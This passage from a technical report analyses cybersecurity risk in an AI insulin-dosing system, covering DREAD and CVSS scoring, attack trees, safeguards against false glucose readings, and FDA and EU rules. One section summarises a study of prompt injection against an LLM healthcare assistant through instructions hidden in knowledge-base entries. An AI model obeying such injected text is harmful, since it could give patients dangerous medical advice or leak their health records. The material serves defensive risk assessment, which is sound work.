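| Affected users | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Discoverability | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 6.2 | 5.6 |

Neither flaw reaches 6.5, although altered readings could kill the patient. This is partly because the damage scale covers only data and computer systems. A score of 8 means compromised user data, and 10 means the destruction of the whole system. If an analyst rated a death as a 10, the average would rise to 6.6, and the company would have to fix the flaw.

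Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* criticises DREAD for this kind of inconsistency, since raters have no firm basis for choosing between a 6 and a 7. It also objects to discoverability, which can change overnight. If nobody had published the flaw in the wireless link, an analyst might rate its discoverability 0, and the 6.6 would fall to 5.0. One post online could raise the score back above the limit. DREAD scores repeatedly conflicted with Microsoft's rules for bugs that outsiders reported, and Microsoft switched to a "bug bar", which defines in advance how serious each kind of bug is.

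Elnawawy and colleagues list detectability among the factors DREAD covers, but they mean something different by it. They treat a flaw that is easy to detect as a lower risk, presumably because the manufacturer can find it. DREAD gives the same flaw a higher score because an attacker can find it. They also note that none of the methods they reviewed considers how easy a problem is to fix, and the Shostack blog contains a similar criticism of DREAD. A team ranking its scenarios would therefore benefit from recording separately how hard each problem is to fix.

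### CVSS and its medical version

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Many CVE records already include a score that analysts can use. Under version 3, the US standards institute NIST labels scores from 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 or above critical.

In version 3.1, the base score for an attack that stays within one system is

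impact + 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. The four factors represent how close the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). The impact depends on how far the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The altered-readings scenario scores 2.84 on the second part, since the attacker must be within radio range but needs no privileges or help from the user. A complete loss of integrity adds 3.60, and the total is rounded up to 6.5, or medium. The phone flaw scores 3.3, or low, if it requires an app already on the phone and reveals only some of the patient's information.

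The formula contains nothing about insulin, so a similar flaw in a bathroom scale could also score 6.5. Elnawawy and colleagues likewise object that CVSS rates an outage of a glucose system like an outage of a web application. Version 4.0, released in 2023, partly addresses this. According to CERT/CC's *Safety*, an analyst can mark a flaw as a safety problem if the possible harm to people or the environment is more than negligible. SecurityWeek reports that safety appears in both the supplemental and environmental parts of the scoring system. Only the environmental part can affect the score, and only if someone fills it in for the particular device.

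MITRE's *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (2019) guides analysts through CVSS version 3.0 by asking how clinics and patients use the device. If analysts don't know an answer, they must assume the worst case. Some answers trigger a warning that the flaw may affect patient safety and need a separate hazard analysis.

The evidence for the rubric is encouraging but thin. The FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* describes trials with four manufacturers, which scored seven real flaws and seven theoretical ones. Of the six rescored real flaws in its results table, three kept the same severity label, two received a lower one and one received a higher one. The score for that last flaw rose from 5.3 to 8.0 after the team considered effects that the original report had left out. In three cases, separate teams scored the same flaw and chose the same label.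 By comparison, two official US sources gave fully matching ratings to about 37% of the medical device flaws they had both scored.

Participants thought the rubric's scores were more accurate, but no outside standard existed to check them against. The FDA qualified the rubric only for disclosing flaws in devices already on the market. A company could still use the rubric's questions during design, when the device is easier to change.

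### Starting with severity

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing safety risks in medical devices. Engineers who follow it estimate how severe and how probable a harm is, then compare the result with limits the manufacturer has set. The guidance document AAMI TIR57 and the standard ANSI/AAMI SW96 extend this process to security. ANSI, the US standards body, says SW96 covers design, production and the period after production.

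In guidance from February 2026, the FDA recommends that security assessors judge exploitability, meaning how readily someone could use a weakness, instead of estimating probability as safety assessors do. The FDA says that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modelling. It also recommends keeping the exploitability assessment separate from the safety assessment but connected to it.

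Severity can be ranked more reliably than likelihood. Safety engineers often split the probability of harm into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then injures someone. The first is hard to estimate because it depends partly on an attacker's choices, but clinicians and patient simulators can help estimate the second. For example, they could estimate how often an unneeded 1.2 units of insulin would harm a sleeping patient.

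Ranking by severity can reverse the CVSS order, as these illustrative scenarios show.

| Scenario | Worst plausible harm | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone nearby alters the readings, causing an overdose | Death | 6.5 |
| Someone nearby blocks the readings for hours, so the patient gets too little insulin | Hospital treatment | 6.5 |
| A thief copies old readings from a backup server over the internet | Loss of privacy | 7.5 |

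CVSS ranks the theft highest because the attacker can be anywhere in the world, but a team concerned with patient safety would rank it last. Ranking by severity alone puts almost every scenario involving a dose in one large top group, because almost all of them could end in death. The team can then order the scenarios within that group by exploitability.

### When a minor flaw completes an attack

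All these methods can give misleading results if the analyst scores each device alone. A flaw that only lets an attacker read data on the phone seems less serious than one that lets an attacker change the meter's readings, but the attacker can use the phone data to make false readings more believable. Similarly, Elnawawy and colleagues argue that someone who can see the pump's commands but not change them poses a low risk to the pump but a high risk to the whole system.

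A sensible rule is to give each weakness the severity of the worst attack it helps to complete. The phone flaw, rated low under CVSS, would then move into the same severity group as the altered readings. It might still rank below them if the app accepts any number, because the attacker would not need the flaw.

How much the phone data helps an attacker is still unknown. In their 2024 glucose experiment, Elnawawy and colleagues simulated only attackers who could read the other values. Repeating the experiment with attackers who cannot read them would show how many attacks the phone flaw makes possible.

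### Probabilities on an attack tree

If a team is willing to guess at probabilities, an attack tree can combine them. Suppose there are three ways to make the insulin model receive a false high reading, with these invented chances of success against one patient in a year:

- Altering the reading on the wireless link: 0.02
- Altering it on the phone: 0.01
- Falsifying it at the sensor: 0.005

If the routes are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.9653. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9653 = 0.0347, or about 3.5%.

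Encrypting only the wireless link would reduce this probability to 1 − 0.99 × 0.995, or about 1.5%. Authenticating each reading from the sensor to the model would block attacks through both the link and the phone, leaving 0.5%. The tree's estimates therefore give the team a reason to pay for end-to-end authentication.

The assumption of independence has a limited effect on the first calculation. Suppose the link, phone and sensor all contain the same faulty software, so that an attacker who can use the least likely route can also use the others. If the individual probabilities stay the same, the total falls to 2%, the chance of the most likely route. Whether or not the routes are independent, the total cannot exceed 3.5%, the sum of the three probabilities.

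The assumption matters much more after the team adds the safeguard. Suppose every meter uses the same secret key to authenticate its readings, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone extracts the key and uses it against every patient. Each patient's annual risk is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.995, or about 1.5%, three times the estimate of 0.5%. For 10,000 patients, the original estimate implies about 50 separate attacks a year, but the shared key adds a 1% chance each year that all 10,000 are attacked at once. Giving each meter its own key would prevent one theft from affecting everyone.

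A Bayesian network can represent a weakness shared by several attack routes because it lets one cause feed into all of them. Huang and colleagues use one in ASTRAL, their tool for reconstructing incomplete system designs, to estimate risk and compare sets of countermeasures. But someone still has to supply or generate the starting probabilities, and the calculation cannot correct them if they are wrong.

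### Whether attack probabilities mean anything

The FDA's doubts about probability are well founded. In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no reported real-world attack on a glucose management system. If researchers had reliably observed a million patients for a year without an attack, they could say with 95% confidence that that year's attack rate was below about three per million patients. In that case, the 2% in the example would be far too high for an ordinary patient.

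That still wouldn't give a safe estimate for the next year. Someone might publish an easy method of attack, and past attacks may have been mistaken for sensor faults. Risk also varies between people, because attackers choose their targets. Former US Vice President Dick Cheney revealed in 2013 that he'd had the wireless functions of his heart implant turned off for fear of an assassination attempt. His doctors could have learned very little about his risk from an average over all patients.

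Attackers can also change their plans in response to safeguards. If authentication closes two routes, some attackers who would have used them may try the sensor instead, which would raise the probability of a sensor attack above 0.5%.

Rough estimates can still help a team choose between safeguards if the team checks how large an error would change the decision. In the example, authentication leaves only the sensor route, at 0.5%, while protecting only the sensor leaves the other two routes, at about 3% combined. Authentication is therefore better unless the sensor attack is more than about six times as likely as the team guessed. This comparison is more useful than the 3.5% figure, which nobody should present as a forecast.

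### A healthcare assistant scored path by path

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) use CVSS scores instead of yearly probabilities. They apply the scores to an attack-defence tree, which shows safeguards next to the attack steps they make harder. They studied a design for an assistant that uses a large language model, health records, a translator and a medical knowledge base to answer questions from patients and clinicians. An attacker can inject false data as text, for example by hiding an instruction in a knowledge-base entry that the assistant later reads.

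The researchers considered three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and cutting off access to them. They divided most attacks into gaining access and a subsequent action. They gave each step the exploitability score of a similar published vulnerability. The tree uses the score of the easiest step when the attacker has a choice, and of the hardest when the attacker must complete several.

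With no safeguards, 13 of the 15 attack branches scored 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to the similar conditions they assumed and CVSS's coarse scale, and say that the tree still shows where each attack is vulnerable. That is useful for designing safeguards, but a team could not use 13 tied scores to decide where to start. The three goals also have the same impact score of 3.60, so the method rates dangerous medical advice no worse than a leaked record. Their companion paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), ranks the risks by likelihood and impact instead.

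They then recalculated the score for injected instructions under four sets of safeguards. Cost is rated from 1 (a minor change) to 4 (a major programme).

| Safeguards | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – |
| Tie each session to a trusted device | 6.5 | 3 |
| Strengthen all five ways in, including logins and network links | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up incoming text and separate it from instructions | 5.9 | 1–3 |
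| Strengthen all five ways in and require human approval for high-impact actions | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Securing one entry point helps only a little because the attacker can use another. Handling text more carefully provides much of the improvement and may require few resources. Human approval could still stop a harmful instruction that got through, but the scoring rule doesn't reflect this. Once getting in is the hardest step, making the next step equally hard doesn't change the score.

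The 5.3 figure is probably too optimistic for false data in the knowledge base. The calculation assumes that the attacker is a malicious user or first takes over a user's account, device, key or connection. Someone who can edit the knowledge base needs no such access, so better user logins would not stop them. That route needs its own controls on who can edit the entries and how the assistant treats the text in them.

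These scores also come from the researchers' judgements about how much each safeguard helps. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, by contrast, measured how often real attacks on their chatbot succeeded before and after they added safeguards.

### What each safeguard can do

The safeguards for the insulin system work at different points, from the sensor to the final dose.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What defeats it | Main cost |
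|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated messages | Changes between sensor and model | A false reading at the sensor, or a stolen key | Some meters will no longer work with the app |
| Independent sensor | Falsification of one sensor | A phone or link that both sensors share | Another device or more finger-prick tests |
| Plausibility checks | Impossible values and sudden jumps | Gradual, believable changes | Rejection of some true readings |
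| Anomaly detection | Unusual combinations of readings, meals and doses | An attacker who imitates the patient's normal pattern | False alarms |
| Robust training | Some poisoned data and adversarial examples | An ordinary false reading | Some accuracy on clean data |
| Dose limits outside the model | Large overdoses, whatever the cause | Repeated small doses | Too little insulin when the need is real |
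| Human confirmation | Doses that a person has reason to doubt | False data on the display, tiredness or sleep | Delay and effort |
| Safe fallback | Harm from acting on data the system has rejected | An attacker who triggers it deliberately | Less precise treatment |

**Authenticated messages.** The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a code for each reading, and the model's software checks the code before using the reading. Each message also needs a counter or timestamp, or an attacker could replay an old reading with its valid code. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider adding their own protection underneath Bluetooth, in case someone finds a flaw in Bluetooth. The check should continue beyond the phone, since malware on the phone could alter a reading after it arrives. The main obstacle is commercial, because the app company needs every meter manufacturer to cooperate. An app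 that works with nine meter models might have to drop those that cannot authenticate their readings.

**Independent sensors.** If an attacker has a 2% chance of falsifying each of two sensors, and the attacks are independent, the chance of falsifying both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If both sensors send their readings through the same phone, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking control of it, the chance of falsifying both rises to about 1.04%, or 26 times as much. A finger-prick meter with its own display avoids this problem, provided the patient compares the two readings before typing anything into the phone.

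**Plausibility checks.** Simple range limits would have done little in the 2024 glucose experiment, because the false readings stayed within the range of real ones. A limit on the rate of change would be harder to pass. If the app limits changes to 4 mg/dL per minute, a reading can rise by at most 20 mg/dL every five minutes, so an attacker would need four false readings over 20 minutes to move it from 100 to 180 mg/dL. This gives the patient more time to notice, but it does not stop an attacker who is willing to wait. A stricter limit would slow the attack further, but it would also reject more genuine changes after meals.

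**Anomaly detection** can make false data harder to construct by comparing readings with meals and insulin doses. In the cholesterol example from Haque and colleagues, it doubled the number of measurements the attacker had to alter.

False alarms are the main difficulty. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the patient gets about three false alarms a day and will probably start ignoring them. Even a rate of 0.01% means about ten a year. If the probability of an attack is the invented 3.5% a year and each attack triggers one alarm, about one alarm in 300 would be genuine. The detector may still be worthwhile if it also catches sensor faults, which are much more common. Most alarms should probably trigger another reading rather than an attack warning.

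**Robust training.** In the pedestrian detector that Zhang and colleagues tested, the defences lowered the miss rate by 8.9 percentage points when the training data was poisoned, but raised it by 1.5 points when the data was clean. On the average miss rate alone, the defences are worth using only if the chance of such poisoning is above about 14%:

1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 8.9) = 0.144

A company might reasonably accept the drawbacks of robust training at a lower probability of attack to avoid the worst case. In the insulin system, though, robust training would not help when an accurate model receives a believable false reading.

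A program separate from the model, or the pump itself, can refuse a dose above a set amount. In the GlucOS test, such limits kept simulated patients in the target range most of the time, even though the algorithm requested overdoses. The limit has to cover the total dose over several hours. If the system only limits each dose to 0.6 units, the patient's glucose in the running example falls from 100 to 70 after one unneeded dose and to 40 after two. The program also needs its own record of the insulin delivered, because an attacker might hide earlier doses from the model. A tight limit will leave some patients with high glucose after a large meal, so clinicians need to help set it.

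**Human confirmation.** Nagaraja and Bahsi give human approval their highest cost rating because it requires staff and continuing work. At home, the patient would have to do this work, and cannot confirm a dose while asleep. Asking for approval every time also encourages people to press "yes" without thinking. The app could instead ask for a finger-prick test when a dose is unusually large or does not fit the recent pattern. The result would give the patient new information for judging the dose.

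**Safe fallback.** Stopping all insulin when the system rejects its data would be dangerous for many patients, so the pump might instead return to a background rate that a clinician has already set and tell the patient to dose by hand. An attacker could force this change by jamming the sensor, so engineers should test how patients fare after several hours on the fallback. The FDA guidance warns more generally that a control for a security risk must not create a new safety risk, or the reverse.

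### Choosing a combination

A second safeguard adds little protection if the same attack defeats both. A plausibility check and an anomaly detector that both rely on the phone's data could fail together when malware takes over the phone, but a dose limit inside the pump would still work.

For the insulin system, a limit on total insulin, enforced outside the model, is probably the best place to start. It reduces the harm from all three routes in the attack tree and from sensor faults and typing mistakes. Authentication would come next because it closes the two routes the team considers most likely. A finger-prick test before unusually large doses would reduce some of the remaining risk, including from false readings at the sensor. These safeguards would not do much about false low readings that lead the system to withhold insulin, so the team also needs either an alarm that does not depend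 on that sensor or regular finger-prick tests.

The team should then rank the scenarios again and repeat its attack experiments on the complete system. The testers need to know how the safeguards work and try to bypass them, because replaying the original attacks alone only tests the safeguards against an attacker who is unaware of them.

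## What regulators ask for and what manufacturers have filed

A company has to convince a regulator that its hazard analysis and safeguards for an insulin system are adequate. US law requires some of the supporting documents, but the FDA only recommends others, including the threat model. A company can therefore meet every explicit legal duty and still overlook the risk of a false glucose reading.

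### Binding duties in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*) applies to "cyber devices", which can connect to the internet, contain software that the applicant has validated, installed or authorised, and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA's current guidance on security before release, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), counts a device with Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect, even if the manufacturer never intended it to go online. The dosing app and a glucose meter that sends readings over Bluetooth are almost certainly both cyber devices.

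A company that applies to sell a cyber device must:

- submit a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after release, including those that outsiders report
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device "and related systems" are secure
- issue patches on a regular, justified cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks
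- submit a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software

These duties took effect on 29 March 2023. *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) stated that in October the FDA would add them to its "refuse to accept" checklist, which lets staff turn away an incomplete submission before reviewing it. The duties apply when a company files a submission, including one for a change to an older device. A device that the FDA authorised earlier may never have gone through this check if it has not needed a new submission.

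Manufacturers must also follow the FDA's quality management rules. Since 2 February 2026, the rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires documented risk management and software validation. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA reissued its June 2025 cybersecurity guidance in February 2026, partly to match the new rules.

### What the FDA recommends

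The guidance is not binding, and "should" in it means a recommendation. The table separates its main requests from the duties in section 524B.

| Topic | Section 524B requires | The FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | No specific document | A threat model of the whole system, with its assumptions and the reason for choosing the method |
| System-wide risk | Reasonable assurance for the device and related systems | Separate but connected safety and security assessments, with diagrams of every connection |
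| Software components | An SBOM | A machine-readable SBOM, with each component's level of support and end-of-support date |
| Known vulnerabilities | A plan and patches | A safety and security assessment of each one, and an account of how the company found it |
| Testing | No specific test | Tests of each safeguard, hostile inputs and chains of vulnerabilities, plus attempts to break in |

Manufacturers would be unwise to treat the last column as optional. The FDA considers security part of a device's safety and effectiveness, so reviewers can ask for more evidence and reject a device if the answer is inadequate. The guidance gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. A company can use a different approach if it shows that the approach satisfies the law.

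The FDA recommends a threat model that covers supply, manufacturing, installation, connections to other devices, updates and disposal. For a hospital device, it advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the network and can alter, drop or replay messages. Under that assumption, a hazard analysis can't rely on the hospital's firewall to block an attack.

The FDA also asks for four kinds of diagram with explanations. One shows the whole system, another shows how an attack could harm many patients at once, and a third traces software updates from the server to the device. The fourth kind covers particular functions, such as delivering treatment, in which a breach could affect safety. For the insulin system, the multi-patient diagram would naturally show a poisoned model or a compromised cloud server. A company that considered only attackers within radio range of one patient would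 have little to include in that diagram.

Neither section 524B nor the guidance requires STPA-Sec, STRIDE or any other specific method. A reviewer therefore can't reject a file just because the company used STRIDE, but can ask why STRIDE suited a device that controls insulin.

### Where false data can slip through

The FDA addresses false data more directly than the statute does. It says that altered data on the link between a continuous glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump could hurt a patient, and it recommends authentication there. It also warns that authentication does not prove that data are valid, and suggests checking that values fall within safe limits.

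The false reading of 180 could pass both checks if it came from a compromised meter. The recommended tests include "malformed and unexpected inputs", but this reading is neither. A company could follow these recommendations fairly closely without ever testing a believable false reading, unless its threat model had identified one.

The law's phrase "related systems" also may or may not cover a glucose meter that the patient bought from another company, a question central to false data injection. The FDA's examples, which are not exhaustive, are mostly things the manufacturer controls, such as its own update servers, along with connections to hospital networks. The FDA's recommendation on threat modelling does cover such a meter, because the agency defines the medical device system to include other connected devices.

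Companies can submit less documentation to the FDA for changes that are unlikely to affect security. One of the FDA's examples is a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. Retraining a glucose model on new readings could fit that description, even if an attacker had falsified some of them. The FDA says it will still consider known security concerns, but it can't consider poisoning that no one has noticed. A reviewer should therefore ask where the new training data came from, whatever category the company has chosen for the change.

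### The draft guidance on AI

The FDA published separate draft guidance on devices with AI software in January 2025. Mitra and colleagues list the risks it links to cyberattacks: data poisoning, model evasion, model inversion and theft, data leakage, overfitting, bias, and performance drift caused by an attacker. Model evasion refers to adversarial examples, so an analyst using only these names might still miss an ordinary false reading.

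The draft's requests about data are more detailed, and several would help a reviewer look for poisoning. The FDA asks companies to describe:

- where and when they collected the data, and how they cleaned it
- who labelled the data, what instructions those people had, and how the company corrects wrong labels
- how they established the "reference standard", the best available version of the truth, and how uncertain it is
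- how they store the data securely and keep track of versions
- how they kept the test data away from the developers

The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. The FDA's stated concern is bias, because the test will not reveal a misleading pattern that both sets contain. Using different sites also makes it less likely that one attacker has corrupted both sets, although two clinics may use the same vulnerable meter. The question about the reference standard is hard to answer for a glucose forecaster because its labels come from its own sensor.

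This guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put it on its "B-list" for fiscal 2026, meaning it would publish the final version if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Even the final version will only make recommendations. For now, a reviewer can draw questions from the draft but cannot treat a missing answer as a breach of it.

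### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It explicitly requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It also covers systems that keep learning after release, whose biased outputs could feed back into later training.

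Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. That would include the insulin system, because software whose advice could seriously harm a patient falls into one of the higher device classes. An altered glucose reading doesn't have to make the model err, so it fits Article 15's general duty better than its list of attacks.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, was to apply these requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 it proposed a reform of the device rules that would stop the high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. Manufacturers should check the current consolidated text before relying on the 2027 date.

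The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, with longer transition periods for some older products. It requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security, and to specify the minimum security measures that users need. If a device is meant to work with other equipment, the whole combination must be safe. This requirement gives a reviewer a legal basis for asking about the patient's meter. Non-binding EU guidance from 2019, MDCG 2019-16, explains how to meet the security requirements.

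Neither the AI Act nor the device regulation requires STPA-Sec. Article 15 of the AI Act names attacks that a company may need to defend against, but leaves the company to work out how those attacks could reach its own device.

### A more prescriptive standard for vehicles

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, describes the steps of an analysis in more detail. Engineers identify what needs protection, describe threats to it, rate the possible damage, trace attack paths, and rate how feasible each path is. They then calculate the risk and decide what to do about it. The damage ratings cover safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy. Engineers can rate feasibility by the time, expertise and equipment an attacker needs, which is similar to the FDA's preference for assessing exploitability rather than probability.

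ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but many carmakers use it to help show that they comply with UN Regulation No. 155, which requires them to have a cybersecurity management system before they can get approval for vehicles in the EU and other places that apply the regulation. The standard specifies what an analysis has to produce and leaves engineers free to find threats with STRIDE, attack trees or STPA-Sec. A reviewer can therefore expect a car's file to include a feasibility rating for each attack path, whereas medical device files may be organised quite differently.

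### What the two studies of filings measured

Two overlapping teams of researchers have examined what manufacturers told the FDA about security, and both reported widespread gaps.

| | Elnawawy and colleagues | Mitra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 20, chosen from 521 | Devices on the FDA's list, which had passed 1,000 |
| Date of the data | Late 2022 | April 2025 |
| Evidence | Public premarket summaries and manufacturers' websites | Public premarket summaries |
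| No information or inadequate methods | Over 80% of manufacturers | Over 65% of devices |

Elnawawy and colleagues chose their 20 devices to cover different medical fields, users and types of product. They left out dentistry and haematology because there was too little public information about devices in those fields. Their table of risk assessments lists "None" for 11 devices, including the One Drop glucose system and the bone-density software ABMD, and "inadequate information" for a twelfth. Those 12 devices make up 60% of the sample.

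For the figure to exceed 80%, at least 17 of the 20 devices would have to fail, so at least five of the devices counted as failing must have had summaries that described some kind of assessment. Some of these assessments are easy to criticise. One summary cited a "moderate level of concern", a software risk rating that provides little information about attackers. Another mentioned compliance with HIPAA, a US health privacy law, which does not show what would happen if someone altered an image. A third cited general standards for device risk and software development.

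However, four of the remaining eight summaries, including d-Nav's, cited the FDA's cybersecurity guidance of the time. Even if the other four all failed, the total would be 16 out of 20, or exactly 80%, so any higher figure must include at least one company that reported following the guidance. The researchers applied a stricter standard than the FDA's, mainly because they wanted companies to analyse peripheral devices. Their standard is reasonable for safety, but the figure does not measure non-compliance with the FDA's guidance.

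Mitra and colleagues covered far more devices, so their 65% figure is the better guide to public filings as a whole. But it combines companies that disclosed nothing with companies that disclosed a method the researchers considered inadequate. Of the remaining devices, a few had proprietary assessments that outsiders could not judge, and others used existing techniques, which the researchers also considered insufficient for connected devices that use machine learning. The boundary between the 65% and the rest is therefore unclear.

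The drop from 80% to 65% is weak evidence of improvement because the samples differ so much. Even if the 20 devices had been a random sample, 17 out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The change over time within the larger study is better evidence. Mitra and colleagues found that no summary mentioned a security risk assessment until 2014, the year the FDA issued its first final guidance on the subject, and that recent summaries mention one increasingly often.

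### Why a silent summary proves little

A premarket summary is a short public document, while most of the submission stays confidential. The federal rules on what a summary must contain don't specifically require a security assessment, so a company could submit a threat model, an SBOM and several test reports without mentioning any of them in the summary.

The submission date also affects what can be inferred when a summary doesn't mention security. Every device in the 2024 study was on the FDA's list before section 524B took effect, so the study cannot show whether companies comply with it. For a cyber device submitted after October 2023, such an omission is particularly weak evidence that nobody did a security analysis, because the FDA could have refused a file without the required plan and SBOM. For a device from 2012, it is more likely that nobody did one, but the summary still can't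 confirm this.

A summary that mentions security is also weak evidence of what the manufacturer analyzed. "We followed FDA guidance" could describe a careful analysis of the meter, phone and pump, or a review of the app alone. The developers of IDx-DR, the eye-disease software, reported assessing several security risks but left out the camera.

A stronger study would compare complete files with their summaries, which would need the cooperation of the FDA or manufacturers. Hospitals and patients usually can't see the complete file, but the FDA recommends that manufacturers give users an SBOM, a list of the device's connections, and instructions for secure use. Hospitals can also ask the manufacturer for its standard security disclosure form (MDS2). These documents can show an unsupported operating system or an unexplained connection, though probably not whether anyone considered a false glucose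 reading.

### Questions to put to a file

The FDA recommends that companies link their threat model, risk assessment, SBOM and tests. A reviewer with little time can check these links by choosing one dangerous outcome, such as an insulin dose for a patient whose glucose is already normal, and following it through the file. The threat model should show how false data could cause that dose, the risk assessment should rate the harm, and a test should show whether the safeguard works. The reviewer can use the questions below to find particular missing links.

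| Question | Defect it would expose |
|---|---|
| Does the system diagram include meters, phones and pumps from other companies? | The company analysed only its own product |
| Which harmful dose could each threat cause, and in what circumstances? | The file lists "tampering" but never connects it to a patient |
| What happens if a reading is authentic and plausible but false? | The company relies on encryption and range checks |
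| Which attacks become possible if someone combines two minor weaknesses? | The analysts scored each part alone |
| Who could alter the training data, labels or model file? | The analysis begins only when the device is in use |
| Do the training and test data share a supplier or a sensor? | A poisoned model could pass its accuracy test |
| What security checks does a retrained model go through? | The company treats retraining as a harmless change to an algorithm |
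| When did the company last search for known vulnerabilities, and did it limit the results? | The search is out of date or left out older flaws |
| How many patients could one stolen key or compromised server harm? | The analysts considered only attacks on one person |
| Did the tests follow false data all the way to the dose? | A result for the model alone stands in for the whole system |
| How independent were the testers, and can the reviewer see their original report? | The developers checked their own work, or the company left out findings |
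| What treatment does the patient get when the system rejects its data? | A safeguard against overdosing causes underdosing |
| Which risks does the company leave to the patient, and has it tested whether patients can manage them? | The instructions assign a task that users can't do |

The answers need evidence the reviewer can inspect. "All data are encrypted" is a poor answer to the question about plausible false readings because it does not address a compromised meter. A better answer would identify the largest error the system can tolerate, the dose limit that applies, and a test in which the meter reports 180 while the simulated patient's true glucose is 100.

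## What an analysis at the design stage cannot foresee

Even if a company answers all of these questions well when it files, some of the answers could go out of date within months. Patients will buy meters that did not exist when the analysts finished, and researchers will find new flaws in old phones. Other gaps exist from the start because the analysts lacked a document or never thought of a scenario.

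### Users finish building the system

Leveson and Thomas describe how an anti-theft device once stopped a car ferry service in Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with the device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Ferries move parked cars with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferries could not run again until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries both worked as designed, but nobody had analysed them together.

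If an insulin app works with nine glucose monitors, 20 phone models and three pumps, patients can assemble 9 × 20 × 3 = 540 different systems, not counting versions of the phones' software. Hallajiyan and colleagues contrast such systems with cars and industrial equipment, where one manufacturer typically designs both the device and its cloud software.

A company can reduce the problem by supporting fewer combinations of devices. Mitra and colleagues list seven FDA-approved automated insulin systems, and each works with only one or two models of glucose sensor, few enough to test with the system. Five of the seven include parts that the FDA has designated as interoperable, meaning they can communicate reliably and securely with other makers' devices. Supporting fewer combinations gives patients less choice, and a sensor that communicates securely can still give wrong readings.

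A company that wants to support many meters can analyze a generic one, and the analysis will still apply to a meter released five years later. But the company can't learn from it which meters are easiest to attack.

### Parts the documents leave out

An analyst at the design stage could easily miss the Windows 7 computer supplied with the retinal camera for IDx-DR, the eye-disease software. Elnawawy and colleagues found no known flaw in the camera itself, so a search for the camera's name alone would have turned up nothing. The vendor chose not to patch one of the Windows 7 flaws because it expected most users to move to Windows 10. Medical devices typically do not get routine security updates, so a clinic might well have kept the old system.

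This case needed no foresight, because Microsoft had ended general support for Windows 7 in January 2020, before the FDA cleared the surveyed version of IDx-DR in 2022. The developers could have ordered the camera as a clinic would and checked what came with it. That is probably the best remedy for incomplete documents, and it costs little compared with developing a medical device.

The learned model is harder for outside analysts to study because they cannot buy it and inspect its internals. Two surveys by teams with shared members show how much these analysts have to guess.

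| Device | Model type listed by Elnawawy and colleagues | Model type listed by Mitra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| d-Nav (insulin doses) | Two kinds of neural network, including an LSTM | Reinforcement learning |
| One Drop (diabetes management) | A simple neural network | An LSTM, marked as a guess |
| BrainScope TBI (brain injury) | Two kinds of neural network | Logistic regression |

The d-Nav entries could both be right, since reinforcement learning often uses neural networks, but the BrainScope entries describe quite different models. An analyst who picks attacks from the literature to suit the model type could therefore spend weeks on the wrong ones. The analyst can study the simplest attack, a false but believable reading, without guessing the model type.

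### How researchers decided that devices were susceptible

These surveys are the main evidence that existing medical devices are vulnerable to false data injection. For each of their 20 FDA-authorised devices, Elnawawy and colleagues searched for a published attack on the type of model it used, though they had to guess the type in six cases. They then looked for at least one known flaw in the sensors, links or operating systems that the device could use.

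Nine of the 20 worked with another company's sensor or camera in which the search found a known flaw, counting the Windows 7 computer as part of the camera. Four worked with such equipment but the search found no flaw in it, and the other seven used none. An attacker must be nearby to exploit some of the flaws, but anyone on the internet can exploit others.

Mitra and colleagues later reported that 11 of 15 devices were susceptible to false data injection. Twelve of the 15 were also among the earlier 20, so the second figure is not an independent check on the first. The 11 appear to be the devices for which the researchers cite a specific flaw. For the other four, they list only general routes such as Bluetooth or the internet.

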